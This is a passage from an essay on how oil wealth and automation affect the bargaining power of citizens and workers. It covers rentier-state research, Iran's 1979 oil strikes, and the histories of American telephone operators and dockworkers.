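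Ross also checked whether the result came only from the Gulf. When he allowed for other features shared by the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimate for oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. Being on the peninsula was associated with a score 3.74 points lower, while Kuwait's oil would account for only about 0.6 points. Oil may have contributed to the regional difference in ways the equation does not capture, but so may the monarchies' foreign protectors and their history before oil.

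He tested each mechanism by adding a measure of it to the equation. If oil works through low taxes, for instance, its estimated effect should shrink once the equation accounts for taxes.

| Mechanism | Measure added | Relation to democracy | Change in oil's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | Share of revenue from personal, corporate and sales taxes | Positive | 17% smaller |
| Spending | Government consumption as a share of output | Negative | 7% smaller |
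| Group formation | Size of government relative to the economy | Negative | None |
| Repression | Military budget as a share of output | Negative, weak | 6% smaller |
| Repression | Soldiers as a share of the labour force | Negative | 7% larger |

Ross considered the results consistent with all three parts of the rentier effect, though that is generous for group formation. He had no worldwide data on associations, so he used the size of government as a stand-in, reasoning that a bigger state leaves less room for independent groups. But Scandinavia has both big governments and some of the world's strongest unions, and adding this measure to the regression did not reduce the effect of oil. The case studies are much better evidence for the group-formation effect than the regression.

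The taxation result was stronger, but it disappeared when Ross measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one, which suggests that people react to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

He tested eleven measures of modernisation. Democracy was associated with industrial employment and with men's employment in services, but he found no significant link with schooling, life expectancy or urbanisation. He found only weak evidence that oil reduced these kinds of employment. He described all the tests of mechanisms as suggestive because the data were incomplete.

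A more serious difficulty, reported in a footnote to the article, is that oil lost its statistical significance when Ross used country fixed effects. So did nearly every other variable except income and the earlier regime score. Fixed effects give every country its own baseline, so the test measures only whether a country became less democratic as its own oil exports rose. This removes lasting differences, such as colonial history, that might explain both oil dependence and autocracy. It also discards a lot of information. Saudi Arabia was an autocracy throughout the period, so a test of changes within countries cannot show that oil kept it one.

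### The dispute over oil and democracy

In a 2011 article, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea of a resource curse, in which reliance on oil or minerals promotes autocracy. They followed countries as far back as 1800 and compared each with itself before and after it came to rely on these resources. They found no general tendency towards autocracy, and some of their results pointed to a "resource blessing". Only eight of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined showed the pattern that a resource curse would predict.

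The strength of this approach is that it compares a country with what it would have been like without oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2007), an earlier draft, compares Venezuela with neighbouring Colombia, which was also poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. But the draft had to leave Saudi Arabia and Kuwait out of its country-by-country tests because the data don't cover their politics before they became major oil producers. For Kuwait, historians can partly fill that gap with the merchants' revolt of 1910 and the council of 1938.

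Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that the long period it covered hid a recent effect. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did so in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

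The figures below are the yearly chance, in per cent, that an undemocratic country became a democracy. Countries are split by annual oil income per person, first at $100 and then at $500.

| Period | Below $100 | Above $100 | Below $500 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–80 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

After 1980, oil countries mostly missed a wave of democratisation that reached other countries, though they did not become more autocratic. Andersen and Ross therefore objected to comparing oil producers only with their own past. That comparison can make oil seem to have no effect, because it leaves out the countries without oil that became more democratic over the same period.

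The effect held in a model that included country fixed effects and accounted for the spread of democracy within regions. It is modest, however. Andersen and Ross calculated that oil income explains perhaps 4.5 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers after 1984. They also said they could not prove nationalisation was the cause, because they lacked reliable data on when each government took control.

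Their timing fits the argument about bargaining power, since a ruler becomes independent of his people only when the money goes to him rather than to a foreign company. It fits the Gulf cases less well, because Kuwait's ruler dissolved the merchants' council in 1938 and the Saudi government broke the strikes in the 1950s. Both states had small populations, so even a share of the profits may have been enough to make their rulers independent.

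Ross (2015), himself a participant in the debate, reviewed the evidence in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* He concluded that a high level of oil income helps autocracies survive, while a short-term rise has no consistent effect. This may be because rulers need several years of high income to build up reserves and a reliable system of patronage. The review also cites a meta-analysis by Anar Ahmadov, which combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. Oil also makes countries richer, which may favour democracy, and researchers still disagree about how much this offsets the harm.

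Laura Paler's experiment with 1,863 villagers in Blora, Indonesia, provides better evidence on taxation. Ross reports that villagers in the taxation group monitored public officials more, while those in the windfall group did not. This supports one step in the rentier argument, but results from a village experiment may not apply to a national tax system.

Most of the national studies measure elections and limits on rulers but do not count unions or chambers of commerce. They can therefore offer only indirect evidence that oil weakens these bodies, which may be strong under an autocracy or weak in a democracy.

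### Women's work and political influence

In *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), Ross argued that oil reduces women's paid employment in two ways. Oil exports raise the value of the currency, which harms factories that make clothing and other cheap exports, where women in many countries get their first paid jobs. Oil money also raises men's wages and government benefits, so families have less need of a second income. When fewer women do paid work, fewer meet outside the home, organise and press for political rights.

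Ross supported this with worldwide data on oil, employment and women in politics, and by comparing three North African neighbours. Morocco and Tunisia had little oil and developed textile industries that employed many women. Oil-rich Algeria did not develop such industries, and women there had less political influence. All three countries are mainly Muslim and were once under French rule, so religion alone poorly explains the difference.

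Critics replied in *Politics & Gender* in 2009. Pippa Norris used surveys of public attitudes to argue that religious culture explained views on women's equality better than oil did. Mounira Charrad emphasised the political power of kin groups, which shaped family law in North Africa before oil mattered much. Alice Kang pointed to gender quotas, which can bring women into parliament even where few of them have jobs.

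Kang's objection is especially relevant to bargaining power because seats reserved by law can give women a voice without giving them anything to withhold, such as their labour. Ross's argument about employment may therefore hold for women's organisations even where it fails to predict how many women sit in parliament.

### Norway

In 1995 fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of Norway's output, slightly more than the figure Ross used for Iran. Yet oil did no visible damage to Norway's democracy or unions.

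Norway had democratic institutions and strong unions before it found oil. It adopted parliamentary government in 1884 and gave all adults the vote by 1913. Its main union federation dates from 1899 and signed a national agreement with employers in 1935. When drillers found a large oilfield in 1969, more than half of Norwegian employees belonged to unions, and voters could punish any government that tried to govern without their consent. Norway put most of its oil revenue into a national fund, limited how much governments could spend each year and continued to tax its people heavily.

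Norway's experience is not unusual among democracies. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies but made many autocracies more autocratic. Other studies find that oil can undermine poor democracies with weak institutions. Norway was already rich, so its example cannot separate the effect of strong unions from that of wealth.

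Norway's oil workers can also cut off a vital export. In July 2022 an offshore strike threatened much of the country's gas exports while Europe was short of gas. The government stopped it within a day and sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. As in Saudi Arabia, the state refused to let a few workers halt exports. But the Norwegian strikers kept their union, and they could vote against the government at the next election.

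### Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait is harder to explain because its rulers had oil before they had a parliament. Iraq claimed the country within days of its independence in 1961. The emir needed support at home and recognition abroad, so he called an elected assembly to write a constitution. Al-Nafisi (2012), in *Critical Perspectives on the Evolution of a Rentier Constitutional State*, called the result a "rentier constitutional state". Members of parliament could question ministers and force them out, and they used that power far more than their counterparts elsewhere in the Gulf.

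Successive emirs of Kuwait suspended parliament in 1976 and 1986. In August 1990 Iraq invaded, and the ruling family, the Al Sabah, fled. That October the family met opposition figures and other prominent Kuwaitis in the Saudi city of Jeddah. The attendees declared their loyalty to the Al Sabah, and the family promised to restore the constitution. Kuwait elected a new parliament in 1992. The family had paid for its exile with oil money, but it needed the support of other Kuwaitis to show foreign governments that the people wanted their rulers back.

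In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, after long quarrels between members and ministers. He faced no invasion and had less reason to bargain. Kuwait had sustained an active parliament for some sixty years despite its oil, but oil probably made parliament easier to suspend.

### When rulers fear revolt

Rentier theory has trouble explaining why some oil rulers spend generously on their people. A ruler who needs neither taxes nor labour could keep the money, as some have. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) argues that the generous rulers spent because they faced threats of revolution.

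Their main case is Oman. Sultan Said bin Taimur spent little on his people even after oil exports began in 1967, and by 1970 the country had only three modern schools. Left-wing rebels in the southern region of Dhofar by then aimed to overthrow monarchies throughout the Gulf. That year the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Qaboos rapidly built schools, clinics and roads, while British, Iranian and Jordanian forces helped him fight the rebels.

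Eibl and Hertog then compared countries around the world and found that movements that threatened to take over the central government led to more generous welfare in the long run, but only in oil-rich states. Separatist revolts had no such effect, presumably because a ruler can lose a province and stay in power. Countries without much oil may have faced the same danger but lacked the money to respond.

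This finding weakens the simplest version of rentier theory. A ruler who can do without people's work and taxes still needs them not to overthrow him, as Iranians overthrew the shah in 1979. But the benefits went to individual Omanis and households, not to the organisation whose revolt had frightened the government. Qaboos's forces had largely defeated the rebels by the end of 1975, and Oman still bans political parties.

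## Mosques, merchants and oil workers in Iran's 1979 revolution

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the shah of Iran, had a larger army than all the Gulf monarchs combined and billions of dollars a year from oil, yet his government collapsed little more than a year after protests began in January 1978. Oil workers joined the protests that autumn, and the army's commanders declared themselves neutral in February 1979. Clerics, market traders and a small oil workforce did much to bring down this rentier state.

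The shah had ample oil revenue. *A social revolution in the name of a religion?* (Sheikhzadegan, 2018) puts Iran's oil export revenue at $2.5 billion in 1972 and $18.7 billion in 1974. By 1976 oil made up 97.5 per cent of Iran's goods exports. The shah spent the windfall at home immediately, which caused shortages and inflation. Iran also had some 34 million people, so he had much less to spend per head than the rulers of Kuwait or Saudi Arabia.

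### Oil income and the shah's lack of allies

The American sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued in an earlier book that revolutions come about without being deliberately made. In France, Russia and China, she thought, states had broken down under military pressure from abroad and quarrels with their own upper classes, and peasants had then revolted. Iran did not fit this account because its army and police, more than 300,000 strong, had not lost a war, the protests were in the cities, and a mass movement had deliberately set out to overthrow the monarchy.

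*Rentier state and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution* (Skocpol, 1994), first published in 1982, attributes the difference to oil and religion. The shah lived on oil revenue, so he did not have to ally with any class that had power of its own. Iran's dominant class consisted of officials, foreign investors, and Iranian businessmen who relied on the state for contracts and permits. They could do little for him in a crisis, and many moved their money abroad.

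The shah had also weakened the groups that once supported the monarchy. In the 1960s he broke up large estates as part of a reform programme called the White Revolution. An article in The Iranian (1997) argues that the programme lost the monarchy the support of the clergy, merchants and landowners, who had linked it to ordinary people in towns, villages and tribes.

Public employees partly took their place. By 1976 the state employed a third of the urban workforce, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Class System vi. Classes in the Pahlavi Period*. Although they relied on the shah for their pay, he needed them to run the country. Teachers, postal workers, railwaymen and customs staff went on strike in the autumn of 1978.

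### Religious dues and the bazaar

The great majority of Iranians are Shia Muslims, who traditionally owe a religious tax of a fifth of their income after expenses. Believers choose a senior cleric to follow and pay part of the tax to him or his agents. The clerics spent this money on seminaries, students' stipends and charity. The government controlled many religious endowments, but it could not stop these payments as it could have stopped a salary.

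The most important donors were in the bazaar, the traditional market quarter where merchants, craftsmen and shopkeepers worked side by side. They gave each other credit, met at religious gatherings and often asked clerics to settle their disputes, and these ties allowed them to coordinate shop closures. They did not need the state's patronage, and by most estimates they still handled the bulk of Iran's wholesale trade.

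The shah tried to reduce the merchants' role. Graham's *Iran, the illusion of power* describes how merchants blocked a government plan to reorganise the distribution of goods, and the minister lost his post in 1976. The government also blamed merchants for inflation and then imposed price controls, which Misagh Parsa's *Social Origins of the Iranian Revolution* treats as a cause of their revolt. Arang Keshavarzian, who compared the bazaar before and after the revolution, found that it flourished under the shah despite his hostility and kept its own organisation.

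Mosques gave the opposition meeting places and leaders throughout the country. Few other organisations could, because the government had crushed the main secular parties after a coup in 1953. In January 1978 a newspaper article insulted Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric whom the shah had exiled in 1964. *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018) describes how seminary students in Qom then protested, merchants closed their shops in support, and five people died in clashes with the police. Shia custom calls for mourning on the fortieth day after a death, so on 18 February people in several cities gathered to mourn the dead of Qom. Some of the mourners died, and people gathered again forty days later.

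But the cycle faded in June as people grew wary of the violence. Protests revived in August, during Ramadan, and on 8 September soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran and killed 79 people. Three weeks later the US Defense Intelligence Agency still expected the shah to remain in power for the next ten years.

### The oil strikes

The oil industry employed only about 81,000 of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 2.3 per cent, according to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Including subcontractors' staff, the share was 4.5 per cent. The first strikes began at the Tehran refinery on 8 September. One estimate puts the number of oil workers on strike by 24 September at 30,000, while the secret police, SAVAK, counted about 11,000 between 17 and 26 September. A newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past gives a figure of 37,000 by early November, when the strike was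 costing Iran about $60 million a day in crude exports.

Iran produced 6.05 million barrels of oil a day before the strikes, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Iranian Oil Crisis*, almost a fifth of OPEC's output. In early January 1979 a Tehran newspaper reported that the country needed about 960,000 barrels a day for itself, almost four times what it was producing. Output had therefore fallen to roughly 250,000 barrels a day, about 4 per cent of its level before the strikes. Exports had stopped at the end of December and did not resume until March.

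The government tried force, threats and concessions. Soldiers made men in two southern oilfields work at bayonet point, but the men walked out in mid-December. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 oil workers resigned. TIME's *One Man's Word Is Law* reported that workers had won raises of 22.5 per cent and ordered the army out of the fields. By December, however, the strikers' main demand was that the shah leave. In the bargaining model, the two sides can always divide a gain, but no share of the oil money would have both satisfied these strikers and kept the shah on the throne.

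Foreigners could not fill the gap either. In 1977 they made up 13 per cent of the industry's white-collar staff, and many Iranian employees resented the foreigners' pay and seniority. As the strikes spread, contractors took their people out of the country, and one American company chartered three planes in a week. In November, industry sources thought it would take five or six weeks to restore full production even if the strike ended.

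The strikers relied on their own contacts as well as on mosques. One activist, Heshmat Re'isi, taught at an oil industry training centre that received about thirty young workers every three months, and he stayed in touch with them after they went back to different wells. At Ahwaz, in the south, office staff elected sixty representatives by signing their names on a public list. Stopping the refineries took longer because a sudden shutdown can wreck the equipment, and the men who ran the refining process were the last to join.

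Merchants and clerics gave money to support strikers' families through the winter, and Khomeini let his followers put part of their religious dues towards this support. People were queuing for petrol and could not heat their homes, so he also had to prevent the strike from turning the public against him. On 29 December he asked Mehdi Bazargan, a religious liberal politician, to lead a committee that would persuade some strikers to produce fuel for domestic use. This kept the strike popular and gave Khomeini's allies control of it. By late January the committee was issuing permits for oil exports.

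Iran is a difficult case for Mitchell's account of why oil workers were weaker than coal miners. Jafari's *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) argues that strikes on this scale contradict the claim that oil's physical properties prevented workers from mobilising. The objection is sound against a general rule, but Mitchell is still partly right that flexible shipping protected customers from local strikes. Oil companies could buy from Saudi Arabia, which raised its output, but this did not help the shah, because his revenue came only from Iranian oil.

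### Why the army broke

Many of the shah's soldiers were conscripts whose relatives were among the demonstrators. Khomeini urged them to desert and told his followers to treat them as brothers. In December guardsmen at a Tehran barracks opened fire on their officers. By January several hundred soldiers a day were deserting. The strikes were also leaving the army short of fuel.

The shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, and Khomeini returned on 1 February. On the night of 9 February, air force technicians at a base in Tehran clashed with the Imperial Guard, the shah's elite troops. Armed leftists and local residents helped the technicians and took weapons from the armouries. Two days later the commanders announced that the army would stay out of politics. Ervand Abrahamian's *Structural Causes of the Iranian Revolution*, first published in 1980, argues that demonstrations and general strikes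 broke an army of 400,000, and that extensive fighting came only in the last three days.

Soldiers' refusal mattered because without reliable troops the government could not clear the streets, guard the oilfields or protect anyone who went back to work. It is less certain that soldiers would have stopped obeying without the strikes, since the army had followed orders to fire in September, when demonstrators were its only opponents.

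### What happened to the victors

Oil workers at first kept much of the power they had won. In MERIP's *Iran's Oil Workers* (1980), a former energy adviser to the shah's government says "real power lies in the oil fields of the south and at the refineries". An adviser to the head of the national oil company complained about the time managers spent talking with workers' committees.

But the workers had no independent national organisation. Each workplace had its own committee, and the one body that claimed to represent the whole industry operated mainly in Tehran. After the shah fell, Khomeini's supporters and their liberal allies organised new elections to the strike committee at Ahwaz, and the share of Marxist delegates dropped from 35 to 15 per cent. Many members of the elected workers' councils, or *shoras*, supported Khomeini but wanted a say in management. Jafari concludes that the state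 repressed the councils and absorbed them into official bodies as it consolidated its power during the war with Iraq, which began in 1980.

By the end of 1981 the government had also banned the National Front, an old liberal and nationalist coalition, and closed the writers' association. Many of the people it arrested or executed belonged to left-wing groups that had fought the shah.

Clerics who disagreed with Khomeini lost their independence too. Ayatollah Kazem Shariatmadari, one of the country's most senior clerics in 1978, objected to a new constitution that gave one cleric supreme power. Security forces crushed protests by his supporters in Tabriz. In 1982 the authorities accused him of knowing about a plot against Khomeini, stripped him of his religious rank and confined him to his house until shortly before his death in 1986. The state also began to appoint the leaders of Friday prayers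 and to finance seminaries. Officials still invoked the bazaar in speeches, but Keshavarzian found that the new government's economic policies unintentionally reduced the bazaar's ability to mobilise.

The Islamic Republic still needs oil revenue, but its workers now find it harder to organise. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Oil Industry Workers Go on National Strike in Iran* covers a wave of strikes in 2021 and reports that most Iranian workers have temporary or blank contracts. The Middle East Forum's *Why Iran's Oil Workers Have Not Struck* argues that the government designed the energy sector to prevent a repeat of the 1978 strikes. The think tank opposes the Islamic Republic, and weak contracts have other causes, but security forces do move quickly against strikes. New Lines Magazine's *From Woman, Life, Freedom to Anyone Better Than These* describes how a currency collapse in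 late December 2025 nearly halted trade in the bazaar. Protests spread across the country, and the state brutally suppressed them.

### Rival explanations

Skocpol's account of the rentier state explains why so few people defended the shah, but not why he fell when the Gulf monarchs, who relied on oil at least as heavily, stayed in power. Her second factor, Shia Islam, helps explain the difference. She thought religion could sustain a revolution only where the state was vulnerable and its opponents had "solidarity, autonomy, and independent economic resources". The blog post *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* (2014) points out that this was a large change to her theory, which had explained revolutions by people's interests and now had to account for ideas as well.

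Some scholars emphasise the shah's own decisions. Under pressure from US President Jimmy Carter and human rights groups, he loosened political controls in the years before the revolution, and in 1978 he alternated between concessions and shootings. He was also secretly ill with cancer. Charles Kurzman, a sociologist, argues that the state was strong when the protests began and that people joined once they believed the movement could win. Sheikhzadegan agrees that the state was strong but thinks the looser controls mattered a great deal.

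The oil strikes give Kurzman's argument some support. Censored newspapers had not reported the demonstrations, but nobody could hide a petrol shortage. When national radio announced a strike at fuel depots near Tehran in October, thousands of drivers rushed to the pumps. The loosening of controls, by contrast, better explains why protests began in 1977 and 1978 than why they succeeded.

Other writers treat the revolution mainly as a religious movement. The French philosopher Michel Foucault, who visited the Abadan refinery in 1978, thought that "political spirituality" moved the oil workers along with everyone else. Jafari objects that such accounts overlook the oil workers' lives, working conditions and informal networks before the revolution. The workers first demanded cheaper housing and higher pay, among other things, and their later demands included an end to martial law and to discrimination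 against women employees. Religious leadership probably does more to explain who took power than why the refineries stopped.

### Automated oilfields and security forces

If the oil industry had been automated, the shah would not have depended on its roughly 80,000 Iranian employees, and he would have kept his revenue and his army's fuel. Automation would have had to cover the refineries, pipelines and export terminals as well as the wells, because a stoppage at any of them could have held up the rest. The opposition would still have had the religious dues, the mosques and the merchants' shop closures, but these had not been enough to defeat him by September 1978.

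The revolution also depended on soldiers who could desert, whether because they had relatives in the crowd or because Khomeini appealed to them. Automated security forces would have removed that condition. They still could not have run a refinery whose staff had resigned. Somebody would also have had to order them to fire, and the shah hesitated to use all the force he had.

A ruler with both would have been much safer than the shah, though he would still have needed people to maintain the machines. Technicians who serviced the air force's aircraft began the final uprising in February 1979. A ruler with automated weapons might need far fewer such people, and could choose them more carefully and pay them better.

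## Telephone workers and dockworkers under automation

Iran's oil workers could stop the refineries because the shah had no people or machines to replace them. American telephone operators once had similar power over telephone calls, but they lost it as AT&T installed automatic switches. Machines also took over most of the work American dockworkers used to do, but dockworkers can still close a whole coast's ports. In October 2024, a three-day strike won them a 62 per cent pay rise over six years.

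### Telephone operators and the dial

In the early telephone system, a caller gave a number to an operator, who plugged a cord into a switchboard to connect the two lines. By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022) notes that an operators' strike could stop almost all service. Operators struck nearly a hundred times between 1900 and 1920, and by 1921 they had more than 160 union branches in 31 states.

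Telephone operators had their greatest success in the spring of 1919, while the federal government was running the telephones as a wartime measure. Goldman's *Resistance in the Digital Workplace* (2021) describes how 3,000 New England operators led a wave of strikes that forced the postmaster general to grant telephone employees the right to bargain collectively. AT&T responded by promoting company unions, which management controlled. By 1923 these had driven out the independent union almost everywhere, according to the official history of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which later organised the industry.

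AT&T began recommending automatic switches for large cities in 1917, before the New England strike. Its engineers expected them to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent. Operators' wages were rising, and AT&T could not find enough young women who met its narrow requirements. Large cities were also becoming too complicated for manual switchboards, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, a few months after the strike.

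Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's size was the best predictor of automation. By 1940, 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500. Among otherwise similar cities, those with an operators' union had about 10 per cent higher odds of mechanisation. Union pressure may therefore have sped up automation, but AT&T had ample reason to automate without it.

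AT&T took almost sixty years to replace its manual exchanges with automatic ones. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote out bills and handled emergencies, so the company had to redesign much of its business around the new switches. Customers also had to learn to dial. The banker J. P. Morgan refused, and AT&T laid a special line to his office so he could keep speaking to an operator. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of AT&T's system in 1930 and 60 per cent in 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978.

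Operators lost their power to stop calls long before most of them lost their jobs. Americans made so many more calls that AT&T's telephone companies, known as the Bell System, still employed 175,000 operators in 1967. By 1981 the number of operators had fallen to 100,000, while the number of technicians had risen from 168,000 to 270,000. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, mostly because clerical and service work expanded. But women already working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years after their city automated.

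### The telephone strikes of 1947, 1971 and 1983

Three national strikes, in 1947, 1971 and 1983, show how the union's position changed as the network became more automatic. *Time* counted nearly 340,000 strikers at the start of the 1947 strike, while CWA later put the number at 350,000. The 1971 figures also come from CWA. The 1983 figures come from *Economy improves; bargaining problems persist in 1983* (Ruben 1984), a US government review of that year's labour negotiations.

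| Year | Strikers | Length | Main gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 340,000–350,000 | Five to six weeks | Up to $4 a week in New York, where unions had sought $12 |
| 1971 | 400,000 | One week | Pay and benefits worth 33.5% over the contract; first cost-of-living clause |
| 1983 | 675,000 | Up to 22 days | Top rates up 5.5%, then 1.5% in each of two years, plus cost-of-living rises; retraining and severance pay |

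In 1947 the strikers could still stop much of the telephone service. According to a New Zealand newspaper report, the Gisborne Herald's *First Strike Breaks* (1947), dial telephones worked almost perfectly, but long-distance service ran at 40 per cent of normal and manual exchanges connected only emergency calls. The strikers lost largely because they were divided among dozens of independent unions in a loose federation. AT&T refused to bargain with them nationally, made no wage offer for three weeks, and then made offers only to unions that agreed not to consult the federation. After five weeks seventeen unions had signed contracts, and the strike collapsed. In June the telephone unions replaced the federation with the CWA.

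By the next national strike, in 1968, callers could dial many long-distance numbers themselves. Time's *Telephones* reported only minor breakdowns while 200,000 workers were on strike. When the union's negotiator had good news, he dialled the union's president in Washington from a New York hotel and got straight through.

In 1971 the union won its largest package ever. The bargaining model would predict a poor settlement, since AT&T could do without its operators more easily than in 1947. But high inflation had made members determined, and 50,000 local leaders had prepared them for the strike. AT&T was also a monopoly whose regulators set telephone rates high enough to guarantee it a fair return. It could expect to recover much of a pay rise from its customers, so it had less reason to endure a long dispute.

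At New York Telephone, 38,000 technicians and clerks then rejected the national settlement and stayed on strike alone for more than seven months, according to *Work & Technology in Telephone*, an article in Dissent by one of the strikers. They lost, even though an automatic network needs technicians more than any other workers, because switches keep working for some time without maintenance and managers could make the most urgent repairs.

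Most customers barely noticed the 1983 telephone strike. The Bell System handled 561 million calls a day, and Time's *A trend-setting settlement* reported that callers mainly had to wait longer for directory enquiries and operator assistance. According to *The Line You Have Reached... Disconnect It!* (Cabins, 2010), an account from the time of the strike that its publisher later put online, 97 per cent of basic service was automated. AT&T also had about 250,000 managers who could fill in, more than one for every three strikers. Many worked twelve-hour days, six days a week, as operators, line repairers and secretaries.

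The strikers kept some leverage because AT&T still needed clerical workers. A court settlement required the company to give up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, which created more clerical work than managers could do on top of their other duties. Cabins, a radical who thought the unions too timid, argues that this work and perhaps a thousand acts of sabotage made AT&T more willing to settle with the strikers. The company dropped its demand that employees pay up to a quarter of their basic medical costs.

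The union's president told members that the contract offered greater job security, but the terms Ruben lists include no promise to keep anyone. They include retraining, earlier warning of job losses and payments of up to $22,200 for some long-serving employees who left. After the break-up, the union lost its single national negotiation and in 1986 had to conduct 48 separate ones. It could still win strikes, but they had to last much longer. In 1989, workers at NYNEX, one of the new regional companies, struck for seventeen weeks to protect their health benefits.

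### Containers and the 1960 agreement

Before containers, dockworkers stowed sacks, crates and barrels by hand, and a cargo ship could spend as long in port as at sea. In April 1956 Malcom McLean, who owned an American trucking company, sent 58 truck-sized metal boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. A crane could lift each box aboard in minutes without anyone touching the goods inside. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* puts the cost of loading loose cargo that year at nearly $6 a ton, compared with about 16 cents on McLean's ship.

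Dockworkers on the Pacific coast belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU). A 1934 strike had won them a single contract for the whole coast and hiring halls where union-elected dispatchers sent men to jobs in rotation. They later gained many rules that made the work last longer. In some gangs half the men rested while the others worked, and dockworkers unpacked and restacked loads that truck drivers had already put on pallets. Harry Bridges, the union's president, concluded that he could delay machinery but not prevent it, so he decided to sell the rules while employers would still pay for them.

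The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960 let employers introduce machines, use smaller gangs and end unnecessary handling. In return, they paid about $29 million over five and a half years. The agreement promised fully registered dockworkers, called "A men", no layoffs and guaranteed them 35 hours' pay a week if machinery reduced their work. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920.

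Output per hour rose by about 40 per cent in five years. Few containers had yet reached the Pacific ports, so most of the early gain came from smaller gangs and the end of the old rules. Trade grew so fast that nobody needed the pay guarantee, and in 1966 the two sides divided the unused money among the men. Employers had saved far more than they paid. By 1980 the coast's ports handled roughly four times as much cargo as in 1960 with about a third fewer hours of labour.

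The remaining jobs became some of the best-paid manual work in the country. The employers' association put average 2021 earnings for full-time dockworkers on the Pacific coast at about $195,000. But the agreement did much less for "B men", who had a lower grade of registration, and for casual workers, who took whatever jobs were left. Eric Hoffer, a San Francisco dockworker and well-known writer, objected that his generation had no right to sell conditions that an earlier one had won.

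In 1966 the dockworkers' union had let employers hire skilled crane drivers permanently, outside the rotation of the hiring hall, and many members feared that these men would become loyal to the company. The arrangement was one cause of a 134-day strike in 1971–72. The U.S. Department of Labor listed only two major stoppages that carried over from 1971 into 1972, this one and the strike at New York Telephone. The dockworkers failed to abolish the permanent jobs. They did win a stronger pay guarantee and a charge on containers that other workers had packed near the ports, while the telephone workers won nothing comparable.

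On the Atlantic coast, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) also made employers pay for lost work. From 1966, New York employers guaranteed regular dockworkers a minimum annual income even when there were no ships to unload. The union also claimed the work of packing and unpacking containers within fifty miles of a port. Ruben reports that the federal labour board upheld this rule in 1983 as "a valid form of work preservation", but that the Federal Maritime Commission went to court to stop it. The commission eventually won, and the packing moved to inland warehouses. The number of registered dockworkers in New York fell from more than 30,000 in the mid-1950s to fewer than 4,000 by the early 2000s.

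### The strike of October 2024

In 1983 the ILA's main contract covered 50,000 workers at 36 ports. When the union struck on 1 October 2024, about 45,000 workers closed ports from Maine to Texas in its first coast-wide strike since 1977. The union had demanded a pay rise of 77 per cent over six years, and employers had offered nearly 50 per cent. On the third day the two sides settled on about 62 per cent, which would raise the basic hourly wage from $39 to $63. They extended the old contract until January so they could negotiate over automation.

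That dispute was about cranes that stack containers in the yard behind the ship. At a few terminals, including some in Virginia, these cranes run on rails and move most containers by themselves, while a worker at a screen guides the last part of the lift onto a truck. Employers called the cranes semi-automated and wanted more because they fit more containers into the same space. Union leaders replied that the cranes did about 95 per cent of the work without a person. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the union.

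The two sides agreed in January 2025, and members approved the contract in February with nearly 99 per cent in favour. It keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may introduce more semi-automated cranes but, according to press accounts, must add at least one dockworker for each new crane. The contract runs until September 2030 and the Pacific coast contract until July 2028, so neither union was due to renegotiate in 2026.

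Estimates of what the strike cost differ widely. The bank JPMorgan put the loss to the American economy at $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, some of which it expected the economy to recover later. The Conference Board, a business research group, estimated $540 million a day. In 2006 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that closing Los Angeles and Long Beach, the country's busiest container ports, for a week would cost $65 million to $150 million a day. The highest figures are close to the value of all the trade that passes through the ports, but a short strike delays most of that trade rather than destroying it. Even the lower estimates are large for a dispute over the pay of 45,000 people.

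Most of this harm falls on importers, farmers and factories rather than on the port employers. The government therefore gets involved, and it does not always help the strikers. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a president can ask a court to suspend a strike or lockout for eighty days. Richard Nixon used this power during the Pacific strike of 1971, and George W. Bush used it in 2002 after employers locked out the same union. Joe Biden refused to use it in 2024, five weeks before an election, and pressed the shipping companies to raise their offer.

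### Why dockworkers kept more of their power

Automatic switches saved a great deal of labour and weakened telephone strikes, because they connected calls without staff and so raised what AT&T could still earn while its employees were out. Container cranes also saved a great deal of labour, but they still needed drivers. In the bargaining model, containers greatly increased the value of what employers and dockworkers produced together, while what employers could earn without the dockworkers stayed close to zero. This made a strike more damaging to employers, so dockworkers could claim a share of the savings even as their numbers fell.

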